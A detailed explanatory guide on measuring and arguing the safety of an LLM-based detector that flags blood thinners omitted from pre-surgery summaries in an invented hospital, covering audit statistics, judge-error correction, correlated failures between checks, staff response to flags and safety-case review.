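Once the detector is in use, staff investigate its flags and record the omissions they confirm. If they review only flagged summaries, this record isn't evidence of the detector's sensitivity, because it leaves out the omissions the detector missed. Suppose the detector flags 1,350 of the year's 1,500 omitted blood thinners. Staff confirm 1,350 omissions, and the detector appears to have found every one, but the other 150 are in summaries that nobody checked. This is **verification bias**, which arises when the detector's output determines which cases people check.

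*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged none, but people who read all the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of them. These notes could not affect the result, because the gate could fail a conversation only for a technical fault or a broken fixed rule. A hospital should therefore score the flag that staff receive, not what a model writes in a log.

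#### Random audit

The direct remedy is the nurse's yearly audit of 1,000 unflagged summaries, provided she picks them at random. Suppose the detector also raises 2,850 false alarms among the 30,000 patients on blood thinners, which leaves 25,800 unflagged summaries, and she finds six omitted blood thinners in her sample. Scaling up gives about 155 missed omissions:

**sensitivity = 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 155) = 90%**

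With only six cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 80% to 96% through chance alone. The nurse may also overlook some omissions, and the hospital can measure how many by mixing seeded ones into her sample. If she catches 80% of those, the estimate of missed omissions rises to about 194 and the estimated sensitivity falls to 87%.

Proving the detector is good takes a far larger audit. To support a long-run rate of at most five misses a year, the nurse would have to reread about 15,000 records and find no misses, which would cost about £100,000.

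#### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many of a second catch have marks. The hospital can do something similar with two detectors, if staff investigate every flag from either one. Suppose detector A finds 1,350 real omissions, detector B finds 1,200, and 1,080 appear in both lists. A found 90% of the omissions that B found. If that share also holds for the omissions B didn't find, the total is:

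**1,350 × 1,200 ÷ 1,080 = 1,500**

The two detectors together found 1,470, so both missed about 30.

This works only if one detector finding an omission doesn't change the chance that the other will find it. Suppose 300 of the 1,500 omissions involve faint scans that neither detector can read. Of the other 1,200, A finds 1,080, B finds 960, and both find 864. The formula gives a total of 1,200, so A again appears to have a sensitivity of 90%, although its true sensitivity is 72%.

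Applying the formula to results from Fox and colleagues suggests that this is a practical problem. Their single prompt flagged at least one flawed note from 77 consultations, and their pipeline did so from 59. Both methods flagged 52 of the same consultations. The formula gives a total of 87, only three more than the 84 that the methods found between them. But the test set had 112 consultations, so the two methods could have missed up to 28. Capture-recapture is useful as a low-effort warning when it shows many misses, but an estimate of few misses needs a random audit to back it up.

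### Correct an omission rate measured by a judge

The hospital may also use an LLM judge to measure how often the summariser omits a blood thinner, since that rate goes into the harm formula. The share of summaries that the judge flags is the wrong figure, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. With specificity defined as the share of complete summaries that the judge does not flag:

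**flagged share = omission rate × sensitivity + (1 − omission rate) × (1 − specificity)**

Solving for the omission rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

**omission rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to LLM judges. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 14% of 10,000 summaries of patients on blood thinners. The corrected rate is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.80, or 5%. The uncorrected rate of 14% is almost three times as high.

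The correction depends heavily on specificity when omissions are rare. If the hospital had estimated specificity at 88% instead of 90%, the formula would have given 2.6%. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the hospital measured the judge on 200 complete summaries and 200 with omissions, the interval would run from roughly 0% to 10%. Adding 1,800 more complete summaries would narrow it to about 3% to 7%, whereas adding 1,800 more with omissions would barely change it. Lee and colleagues recommend running a small pilot, then labelling more of whichever kind of case causes more of the uncertainty. The hospital therefore mostly needs complete summaries to correct the omission rate, but it needs summaries with omissions to prove the detector's sensitivity.

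The formula can also give a negative rate when the judge flags fewer summaries than its false alarm rate predicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) assumed a specificity of 96.8% and set the result to zero whenever the flagged share was below 3.2%. Replacing negative results with zero raises the average estimate. In simulations of antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that the formula overestimated the true rate when that rate was at most 5% and specificity at most 95%, largely for this reason. The hospital's example falls within that range. If a judge flags nothing, as in the coffee-ordering batch, Zhang and colleagues note that no correction can recover the true rate.

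Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Experts label a random sample of the summaries the judge has checked, and the hospital subtracts the judge's average error from its overall flag rate. If the judge flags 70 of 500 labelled summaries and experts find omissions in 25, the judge overstates the rate by 9 percentage points, so an overall flag rate of 14% is corrected to 5%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this gives less variable estimates than the Rogan-Gladen formula in large samples. Lee and colleagues reply that it can be biased when the labelled sample differs from the summaries under study, while the Rogan-Gladen formula still works if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A hospital should probably use prediction-powered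 inference if it can label a random sample of its current summaries, but it needs the Rogan-Gladen formula if it has only a specially built test set.

### Changes that void the results

A judge's sensitivity and specificity often change with the model it assesses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured them for judges that marked two models' answers to biology questions. For the same judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. Reusing one model's calibration for another can even lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model is worse. A hospital that replaces its summariser therefore can't assume that its unchanged detector still works as well.

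A new prompt can have a similar effect. When Asgari and colleagues added a step that broke each consultation into short facts before the model wrote the note, major omissions rose from 24 with an earlier prompt to 47 in 25 notes. Many of the new omissions could be of a kind missing from an older test. The detector's settings matter too. The single fact-listing prompt from Fox and colleagues did badly until the model had room to reason.

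The experts' lists of what each record contains stay valid as long as the records and the rubric do, so a repeat test takes less work than the first. The table gives the author's view of what each change requires.

| Change | What may be different | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New summariser model or prompt | The forms that omissions take | Collect new natural omissions, compare them with the seeded ones, and test the detector on both |
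| New detector model, prompt, threshold or reasoning setting | Which omissions the detector misses | The full detector test, on cases that nobody used for tuning |
| New record system, scanner or letter template | Which facts reach the summariser and the detector | The full test, on records in the new format |
| New drug or other critical item | The detector has no test results for it | A separate test for that item |
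| Different mix of patients | The average sensitivity | Recalculate the average from the results for each type |

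## Check shared blind spots and the human response

Even a detector that passes its test can miss an omitted blood thinner, and the patient then depends on staff noticing the omission. The invented hospital's target of 0.1 harms a year relies on multiplying the detector's miss rate, 1 in 300, by the staff's miss rate, 20%. This is right only if staff notice the detector's misses as often as they notice other omissions. They may not, because a faint letter is hard for the summariser, the detector and the nurse to read.

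### When two checks miss the same omission

If the detector misses a share d of omissions and the staff miss a share s, then:

**share that both miss = d × s + r × √(d(1 − d) × s(1 − s))**

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of misses, and is 0 when they are unrelated. When r is 0, both checks miss 1 omission in 1,500, or one a year, which gives the 0.1 harms. If r is only 0.05, both miss about 1 in 550, and harm rises to 0.27 a year. With these miss rates r can't go above about 0.12, which it reaches when the staff miss everything the detector misses. Then 0.5 patients a year come to harm, five times as many as when r is 0, though a correlation of 0.12 would look negligible in most studies.

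A blind spot has the same effect. If a detector misses the 2% of omissions where the drug appears only in a letter, at least 0.6 harms a year remain, however good it is on the rest. That figure assumes staff notice 80% of those omissions, as they do of others. If the letters are faint scans that staff can't read either, staff could miss all 30 omissions, and there would be 3 harms a year.

### Separately written programs with the same bugs

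Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared failures with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs decides each output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the classic test of this idea. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

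Most of the programs, 23 of them, were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more should have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student made the mistake of forgetting the second case. This bug made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Multiplying the two failure rates would predict fewer than 0.01 shared failures. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so using two universities didn't prevent the problem.

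The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of making inaccurate statements about it.

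In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting still cut failures by about two thirds, from an average of 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

They traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. The hospital could create this problem by giving two detectors the same vague definition of a "current" blood thinner. Both might then decide that a drug the patient paused last week doesn't count.

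### Pair a complex detector with a simple rule

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why multiplying two checks' failure rates doesn't give the rate at which both fail. Some cases are harder than others, so when one check fails, the case is more likely to be a hard one, and the other check is more likely to fail too. Two safety systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands therefore can't be assumed to fail together only once in a million.

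They offer a way round this when one of the two systems is simple enough that it might be perfect, which means that it will never fail in the way that matters, however long it runs. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. A software system with about 100,000 lines of code can shut down the reactor, and so can a much simpler hard-wired system. Let p_A be the chance that the complex system fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple one contains any fault at all. Then:

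**chance that both fail on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B**

Multiplying works here because p_B is the probability that the simple system has a fault, not the rate at which it fails. Whether it has a fault doesn't depend on how difficult a particular case is. The bound covers the worst possibility, that a faulty simple system fails every time the complex one does.

The hospital's rule for the prescription list could serve as the simple system. It covers the 98% of patients on blood thinners who have the drug on that list, which accounts for about 1,470 omissions a year. Suppose the language model misses 1 in 50 of these, and the engineers can justify 90% confidence that the rule has no fault. Then at most 1 in 500 omissions gets past both, which leads to about 0.06 harms a year. That figure averages over a 90% chance that the rule prevents all of this harm and a 10% chance that it has a fault, in which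 case there could be as many as 0.6 harms a year.

The other 30 omissions involve drugs that appear only in a letter. The rule doesn't check letters, so only the model can detect these omissions. About 0.01 harms a year remain if it misses 1 in 50 of them, and 0.3 if it misses half.

Littlewood and Rushby warn that doubts about the two systems may be linked. For example, if the hospital's list of blood thinners lacks a new drug, the rule has a fault, and a model that works from the same list will do worse too. Confidence that every rule is free of faults also falls as the number of rules grows. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, points out that if regulators are 90% sure that each of ten aircraft types is free of faults, they should expect one of the ten to have some. Likewise, a hospital that is 90% sure of each of its ten rules should expect one to have a fault.

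### Language models that make the same mistakes

A second language model from another company may make many of the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one set of 71, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In the two sets of multiple-choice results, having the same developer raised this agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so changing developer removes little of it. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

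Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same developer, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. Other things being equal, a detector from the summariser's own model family is therefore a poor choice.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent evidence a panel of judges provides. The method is the one the hospital used for clustered records, with k judges in place of the records and the average correlation between their errors, r̄:

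**effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)**

Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The questions asked how two sentences relate, and the "right" answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But on a different task, choosing between two responses, the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges.

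*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure, with ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

These experiments didn't involve omissions from patient records. The closest evidence comes from Fox and colleagues, who gave two of their judge prompts to a model from a second family. When the deleted fact was still fully restated elsewhere in the note, neither that model nor the first did better than chance at ranking the flawed note below the complete one, so a hospital that used both would still have this blind spot.

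Majority voting is a bad rule for a safety detector because it discards an omission that only one model detects. In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. The hospital could flag a summary whenever any model does, but this would increase false alarms. Three models that each wrongly flag 5% of complete summaries could together wrongly flag up to 15%.

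### What a different check adds

Using different models still helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured how much more reliable a group of AI-written programs is than a single one. Groups of three or five programs written by different models achieved 43–44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, compared with less than 30% when the same model wrote every program.

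It is hard to tell which models will differ in useful ways. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the writing of 38 models by testing how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together. The more patterns the responses share, the better they compress together. They then looked at the models' wrong answers on ten other tests. Pairs that shared the fewest patterns had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as pairs that shared the most. Pairs whose responses differed most in meaning failed together just as often as the rest. The link with compression was modest, and even the pairs that shared the fewest patterns failed together more often than expected by chance.

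A fixed rule differs more from a language model than another model does. It can't miss a drug just because the name appears in the middle of a long document, though it can miss a misspelled name that a model would recognize.

Adding another data source may help most, because two good detectors still fail together if they receive the same incomplete text. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, which happened because the plane's software poorly filtered false spikes from sensor data and that part of the software had no separate backup. For blood thinners, a pharmacy's dispensing records or a phone call to the patient would provide information that doesn't pass through the hospital's scanner. These sources have their own gaps, but a faint scan wouldn't cause them.

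The hospital can measure what a second check adds by running both on the same known omissions. Here is an invented result for 1,000 of them:

| | Detector B catches it | Detector B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector A catches it** | 965 | 15 |
| **Detector A misses it** | 5 | 15 |

A misses 2% of omissions, B misses 3%, and both miss 1.5%, which leads to 0.45 harms a year. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 0.06%, and there would be 0.018 harms a year, 25 times fewer. The correlation between their misses is 0.60. B catches 97% of all omissions, but the hospital needs it only for those that A misses. Of every 1,000 omissions, A misses 20, and B catches only 5 of those.

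The safest approach is to test the pair as one detector. If each of the 898 omissions in the hospital's test is caught by at least one of the two, the pair meets the 1-in-300 target without any assumption about how correlated their misses are. This still depends on the test including the kinds of omission that both detectors would miss.

### From a flag to a changed plan

A flag prevents harm only if somebody sees it before the operation, confirms that it is right, and makes sure the anaesthetist knows about the drug. Even with a perfect detector, if staff correct 95% of the omissions it flags, 75 a year remain. With the usual checks, these lead to 1.5 harms a year, which is fifteen times the hospital's limit.

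The real figure could be higher, because 1.5 is correct only if staff later notice 80% of the omissions they failed to correct. A nurse who has looked at a flag and dismissed it probably won't look again. If nobody else notices either, 7.5 patients a year come to harm.

False alarms make staff more likely to dismiss flags. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of the 98,500 summaries that don't omit a blood thinner, staff receive about 4,900 false flags alongside about 1,500 true ones, so more than three in four flags are false.

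People who see too many false or trivial warnings start to dismiss them without reading them properly, which is called **alert fatigue**. Warnings about drug interactions in electronic prescribing systems are a familiar example. The risk means that the most sensitive detector may not be the safest. In this invented comparison, staff handle flags less carefully when most of them are false:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
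|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99% | 95% |
| False flags a year | 4,925 | 493 |
| Flagged omissions that staff correct | 80% | 95% |
| Harms a year | 6.2 | 2.9 |

If staff corrected 95% of flagged omissions at both settings, the sensitive setting would be safer, with 1.8 harms a year. The hospital therefore has to measure how staff respond at the setting it plans to use. It can run an exercise on past records with seeded omissions and a realistic rate of false alarms, and count how many of the omissions end in a corrected summary.

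Flags that are quick to check should help. A nurse who sees only "possible omission" has to search the whole record, but can confirm "apixaban, cardiology letter of 3 March, not in summary" in seconds if the flag links to the letter. A quotation may not be enough, though. Clegg and colleagues had their AI agents copy supporting extracts from the record word for word, and found that people could still struggle to match the extracts to the summary because the text was complex.

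Someone also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a flag. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red. A hospital could similarly withhold a flagged summary until a named person has dealt with the flag, so the anaesthetist would have to open the record instead. This is safer than showing the summary with a small warning icon, but with 6,400 flags a year it would interrupt a lot of work.

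### Automation bias

**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. In the invented hospital, an anaesthetist might trust a fluent summary and not open the record, or might take the absence of a flag to mean that nothing is missing.

The first form could be serious. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages. If the hospital's staff did no better than those physicians, they would miss at least 1,000 of the 1,500 blood thinners omitted each year instead of 300, and without a detector at least 100 patients would be harmed instead of 30. The physicians had a different task, so this isn't an estimate for the hospital. We also can't tell from the miss rate alone how much was due to trust in the machine, since people overlook things in documents written by other people too.

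The hospital can separate the two with an experiment. It takes 600 past summaries, each with a seeded omission, and randomly labels half of them "checked, no omissions found". Staff then use them to plan a simulated operation, with the patient record available. If they notice 80% of the omissions without the label and 60% with it, the label has doubled their miss rate. For a detector with 90% sensitivity, the omissions it misses would cause 6 harms a year instead of 3.

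If the hospital finds an effect like this, a better remedy than removing the reassuring label and showing only flags is to require an action that doesn't depend on the flag, such as opening the medication list before every anaesthetic. With only flags, staff would still learn that an unflagged summary is usually fine, so they would probably grow less careful.

### Is human review enough?

Many organisations that use AI to draft documents make a simpler argument, that a qualified person reviews every draft and is responsible for it. This argument has some merit. An anaesthetist can get information that no detector has by asking the patient. The physicians in the message experiment also didn't share the LLM judges' particular weakness at spotting omissions. People may therefore fail on different cases from machines, which makes a second check useful.

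But "human review" can mean very different things. Someone who reads only the summary has almost no chance of noticing that it omits a blood thinner. Comparing the summary with the record is much better, though a reviewer who starts with the summary may look mainly for the facts it already contains. The strongest form of review is to list the critical items from the record before opening the summary. This is slow, and Clegg and colleagues warn that human review quickly becomes a bottleneck in systems that depend on it.

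A signature on a summary shows who is responsible for it, but not how many omissions the signer caught. If the safety case relies on a person to detect omissions, it needs the same evidence as it would for software: a defined task, a test with known omissions, and a miss rate measured under working conditions. For blood thinners, the target would still be 1 miss in 300, while the best published detection rate for human reviewers is 92%, or about 1 miss in 12.

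Anaesthetists overlooked blood thinners before the hospital had a summariser, and nobody asked them to prove a miss rate, so a defender could call this standard unfair. It is reasonable to compare the new arrangement with the old one, and the hospital should measure both. But matching the old arrangement isn't enough under the British test, which requires further reductions in risk where they are reasonably practicable. The old figures also came from people who read the record, so they don't show how often the same people will miss a blood thinner once they have a summary.

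Human review is a much stronger argument when few patients need it. If a search finds the invented hospital's 100 bleomycin patients, a nurse can reread all their records in about 17 hours a year, for about £670. If she catches 92% of the five omissions, an average of 0.4 remain, leading to 0.04 harms a year even if nobody else notices them. Giving the 30,000 patients on blood thinners the same review would take 5,000 hours, cost £200,000 and still leave 2.4 harms a year.

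## Write the argument, have it challenged and keep it valid

The invented hospital has a count of bleomycin patients, a test report for the detector and a record of how staff handle flags. To turn these into a safety case, somebody has to write down which claim each result supports and how the claims together show that patients are safe enough.

### The two arguments in full

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, requires every claim in a safety argument to describe the system and have a direct role in the chain of causes that leads to the hazard. "No more than 130 patients a year have a bleomycin history" meets this rule, but "Experienced engineers carried out the search" doesn't, because it is only a reason to trust the count. Without such a rule, writers tend to include anything that might bear on safety, and the argument gets so long that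 its gaps are hard to see.

Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), where boxes for claims branch down to boxes for evidence. Indented text is enough for arguments as short as the hospital's. This is the low-exposure argument for bleomycin:

- **Summaries that omit past bleomycin treatment pose an acceptably low risk to patients who have a general anaesthetic at this hospital.**
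  - About 100 of these patients a year, and no more than 130, have a bleomycin history.
    - *Evidence:* a search of one year's records for every known name of the drug and its combinations, plus a sample of scanned letters that a person has read.
  - The expected harm is about 0.1 injuries a year. It would be about 10 if the tool and the staff failed every time.
    - *Evidence:* the omission rate in records that mention bleomycin, the staff's miss rate on those omissions, and the anaesthetists' estimate of the chance of injury.
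  - The total harm from all the rare items that the hospital argues this way is tolerable.
    - *Evidence:* the sum of the expected harms in the hazard log.
  - No further safety measure is reasonably practicable.
    - *Evidence:* test records for the text search, and the costs and benefits of each measure the hospital rejected.
  - Staff use the summaries only to plan general anaesthetics.
    - *Evidence:* the software's access rules and its log of refused requests.

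The argument for blood thinners relies on detection and response:

- **Omitted blood thinners injure no more than 0.1 patients a year.**
  - The summariser omits no more than 1,500 current blood thinners a year.
    - *Evidence:* the number of patients who take one, and the omission rate in their summaries.
  - No more than 1 in 300 of these omissions remains when the anaesthetist settles the plan.
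    - The detector flags the omission and names the drug.
      - *Evidence:* the detector's test report, with separate results for each drug and each place in the record.
    - Somebody corrects the summary before the operation.
      - *Evidence:* an exercise with seeded omissions and a realistic number of false alarms, and a test showing that the software withholds a flagged summary until a named person has dealt with the flag.
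  - Staff notice at least four in five of the omissions that remain.
    - *Evidence:* simulated planning sessions with summaries that the detector did not flag.
  - No more than 1 in 10 patients come to harm when nobody notices the omission.
    - *Evidence:* the clinicians' estimate, based on past cases.
  - Staff use the summaries only to plan general anaesthetics.
    - *Evidence:* as for bleomycin.

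The numbers multiply to 0.1 harms a year, but writing them out shows that the test plan leaves no allowance for flags that staff wrongly dismiss. A detector test with no misses in 898 omissions supports a miss rate of 1 in 300, which uses up the whole allowance. If the hospital split the allowance equally, the detector and the staff could each fail 1 time in 600. The hospital would then need to see no misses by the detector in 1,796 omissions and no wrong dismissals by staff in 1,796 true flags.

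It would take less work to send 898 omissions through the detector and staff together and count only those left uncorrected. A realistic exercise would also include about 2,950 false flags. At a minute per flag, true or false, staff would need about 64 hours.

### The confidence argument

The engineers' experience belongs in a separate **confidence argument**, which explains why a reader should believe the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues attach a piece of it to each point where the safety argument relies on the reader's trust: where smaller claims support a larger one, where the argument depends on background such as the hazard log, and where it cites evidence. At each point, the author gives reasons for belief, lists the remaining gaps in knowledge (which Hawkins and colleagues call **assurance deficits**), and explains why those gaps are acceptable.

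Evidence has to be both trustworthy and appropriate to the claim. A carefully run test on discharge letters would be trustworthy, but it would not be appropriate for a claim about summaries written before surgery.

The detector's test report therefore belongs in both arguments. The safety argument cites its result, because catching an omission is one of the steps that protects the patient. The confidence argument has to defend that result. Hawkins and colleagues list six ways in which software testing can fail to support a claim, and all of them could affect the hospital's test:

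| Problem with the test | How it could happen here | What the confidence argument should cite |
|---|---|---|
| The cases don't capture the requirement | Testers deleted drug names but never a drug's status | Comparison of seeded and natural omissions |
| Coverage is incomplete | Very few cases involved drugs recorded only in letters | Number of cases of each type |
| The answer key is wrong | Both expert readers overlooked a drug | Agreement between readers, and results on seeded omissions alone |
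| Testers didn't follow the procedure | Somebody dropped the hard cases | A plan dated before the test, and a list of exclusions |
| Testers used a different version | The supplier updated the model afterwards | Matching version numbers in the report and the live system |
| The results were corrupted | A spreadsheet error deleted some misses | An independent recount from the stored outputs |

No hospital can close every gap in its argument. Hawkins and colleagues accept a gap if contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the argument doesn't depend much on the point in doubt. For example, an insulin pump's design document might contain errors introduced by a word processor. They accept this gap because nobody has reported such a fault, and because tests of the finished pump would reveal a mistake in the document.

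In the invented hospital, the detection argument has much less room for error than the exposure argument. If the bleomycin search missed half the patients, the true number would be 200 and the expected harm 0.2 a year. If the detector missed 5% of natural omissions instead of 1 in 300, the expected harm would be 1.5 a year. Most of the work on the confidence argument should therefore go into the detector's test.

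Hawkins and colleagues also recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share a deficit. The hospital's bleomycin argument has one, because the search that counts the patients and the search that warns about missing mentions use the same list of names. If the list lacks a name, the count is too low and the warning doesn't cover the patients left out of the count.

### Three defeaters

A **defeater** is a stated reason why part of an argument might be wrong. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby made searching systematically for defeaters a central part of their method. The hospital can check a defeater such as "The search would miss a letter that lists only BEACOPP" (another combination for Hodgkin lymphoma that includes bleomycin), but "I'm not convinced by the count" is too vague to be useful.

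*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater gives a reason a claim may be false. An undermining defeater gives a reason the evidence may be unreliable. An undercutting defeater identifies a flaw in the reasoning, so the conclusion could be false even if the evidence is sound. Under Assurance 2.0, the team must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the safety case is incomplete until the team has done this for every defeater.

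#### The drug appears under another name

This defeater undermines the count of bleomycin patients. The hospital can check the count against a source that doesn't depend on the search, such as the cancer unit's treatment records. Suppose the search found 100 patients, but only 32 of the 40 surgical patients whom the cancer unit had treated with bleomycin. If the search finds 80% of all cases, the true number is about 125. But with a sample of only 40, the share could plausibly be as low as 65%, which would mean about 154 patients and make the claim of no more than 130 false.

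The hospital should read the eight missed records, add the names it finds there to both searches, and repeat the check on a different year's patients. Repeating it on the same 40 patients would prove nothing, because the new names came from their records. The cancer unit has no record of patients treated elsewhere, such as the man with the hernia, so even a perfect result would leave some doubt about them. The sample of scanned letters has to cover that group.

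#### The detector was tested only on seeded omissions

Even if a detector missed none of 898 seeded omissions, that may not show that it catches natural ones. This objection is an undercutting defeater, because someone who raises it accepts the test result but denies that the conclusion follows.

In the earlier invented comparison of 59 pairs, the detector missed eight natural omissions. If it missed the same share of all 1,500 omissions, about 203 a year would get past it and 4 patients would be harmed. The defeater would then succeed, and the hospital would have to improve the detector before relying on it. Even a perfect score on the 59 pairs would leave too much uncertainty to accept as a residual doubt.

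A trial period could settle the question. The hospital could run the summariser and the detector in the background while nurses still read every record, and it would collect 898 natural omissions in about seven months. The nurses would be doing most of this reading anyway, so the extra cost would be far below the £120,000 per reader for a separate study. As in the detector test, the nurses would have to list the blood thinners before seeing the summary, and a second reader would have to check a sample.

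#### Use has spread to another department

Suppose the access log shows that the hospital's pain clinic has started to read the summaries before giving spinal injections. This rebuts the claim that staff use them only to plan general anaesthetics.

The pain clinic sees 2,000 patients a year. At the hospital's usual rates, 600 of them take a blood thinner, and the summariser omits it for 30 of those. The detector may flag all these omissions, but the flags go to the pre-assessment clinic, which never sees these patients. If nobody in the pain clinic notices the omissions, 3 patients a year come to harm, which is thirty times the limit for the whole hospital. The bleomycin argument is hardly affected, because the pain clinic doesn't give patients high oxygen for spinal injections.

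The hospital could block the clinic's access that day. If the clinic has a good reason to use the summaries, the hospital needs to send it the flags, measure how its staff respond, and extend the argument to cover its patients before restoring access.

#### Counting defeaters

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to express confidence as the number of defeaters resolved out of the total. This makes unfinished work visible, but it is a poor measure of safety. A case with nine of ten defeaters resolved still lacks adequate support for its detection argument if the tenth is that nobody has tested the detector on natural omissions. An author could also improve the score by inventing trivial defeaters and refuting them.

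### Questions for a reviewer

The reviewer should be someone who had no part in writing the case. An anaesthetist from another hospital would be a good choice, because they may know of an incident or a drug name that the authors don't. For the low-exposure argument, the reviewer can ask:

| Question | Answer that should lead to rejection |
|---|---|
| Where did the count of patients come from? | Staff experience, or a test of the model |
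| What independent source did you check the search against? | None |
| What is the total harm from every item you argue this way? | Nobody has added it up |
| What would it cost to reread only the records of exposed patients? | We costed only a reread of every record |
| What stops other departments from using the summaries? | A memo |
| What number of patients reopens the case, and who watches it? | No number, or no named person |

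The detection argument needs different questions:

| Question | Answer that should lead to rejection |
|---|---|
| What must the detector flag? | Any important omission |
| How many omissions were in the test, and how many did it miss? | A percentage without the counts, or too few cases for the claim |
| How many of them were natural? | None, and we don't plan to collect any |
| How did it do on drugs recorded only in letters? | We have only the overall average |
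| Can the supplier change the model without telling you? | Yes |
| How many flagged omissions ended in a corrected summary? | A clinician reviews every flag |
| What happens if nobody answers a flag? | The summary goes out anyway |

"A clinician reviews every flag" fails because the question asked for a number.

### Do safety cases confirm what their authors already believe?

Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006. He called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, quotes his findings that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety.

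Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with Knight on separately written programs, has criticised safety cases more broadly. Hawkins summarises her main objections. Authors who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest, which is **confirmation bias**. They often write the case after the system is finished, when it is too late to change the design. They also treat the work as a matter of producing a document.

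Honest teams can have confirmation bias too. Suppose a team hopes for a low number of bleomycin patients, and the hospital's first search finds 60. The team may write that number down without checking it. If the search had found 300, the team would probably have looked for duplicates and misread entries, although either number could be wrong.

Defenders of safety cases can point out that Haddon-Cave was condemning a bad one, and that he also concluded that preparing it with proper skill, care and attention would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. But this reply helps only if ordinary teams can reliably write good safety cases, and Hawkins concedes that poor practice is much more common than good.

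Hawkins thinks that a better process will help more than new notations or software. In his method, authors add one level of claims and then stop to look for challenges before they go any further. They can answer a challenge in five ways:

- rebut it
- change the system or the argument
- add a confidence argument
- add an argument about how people will operate the system
- monitor for evidence that the challenge is right

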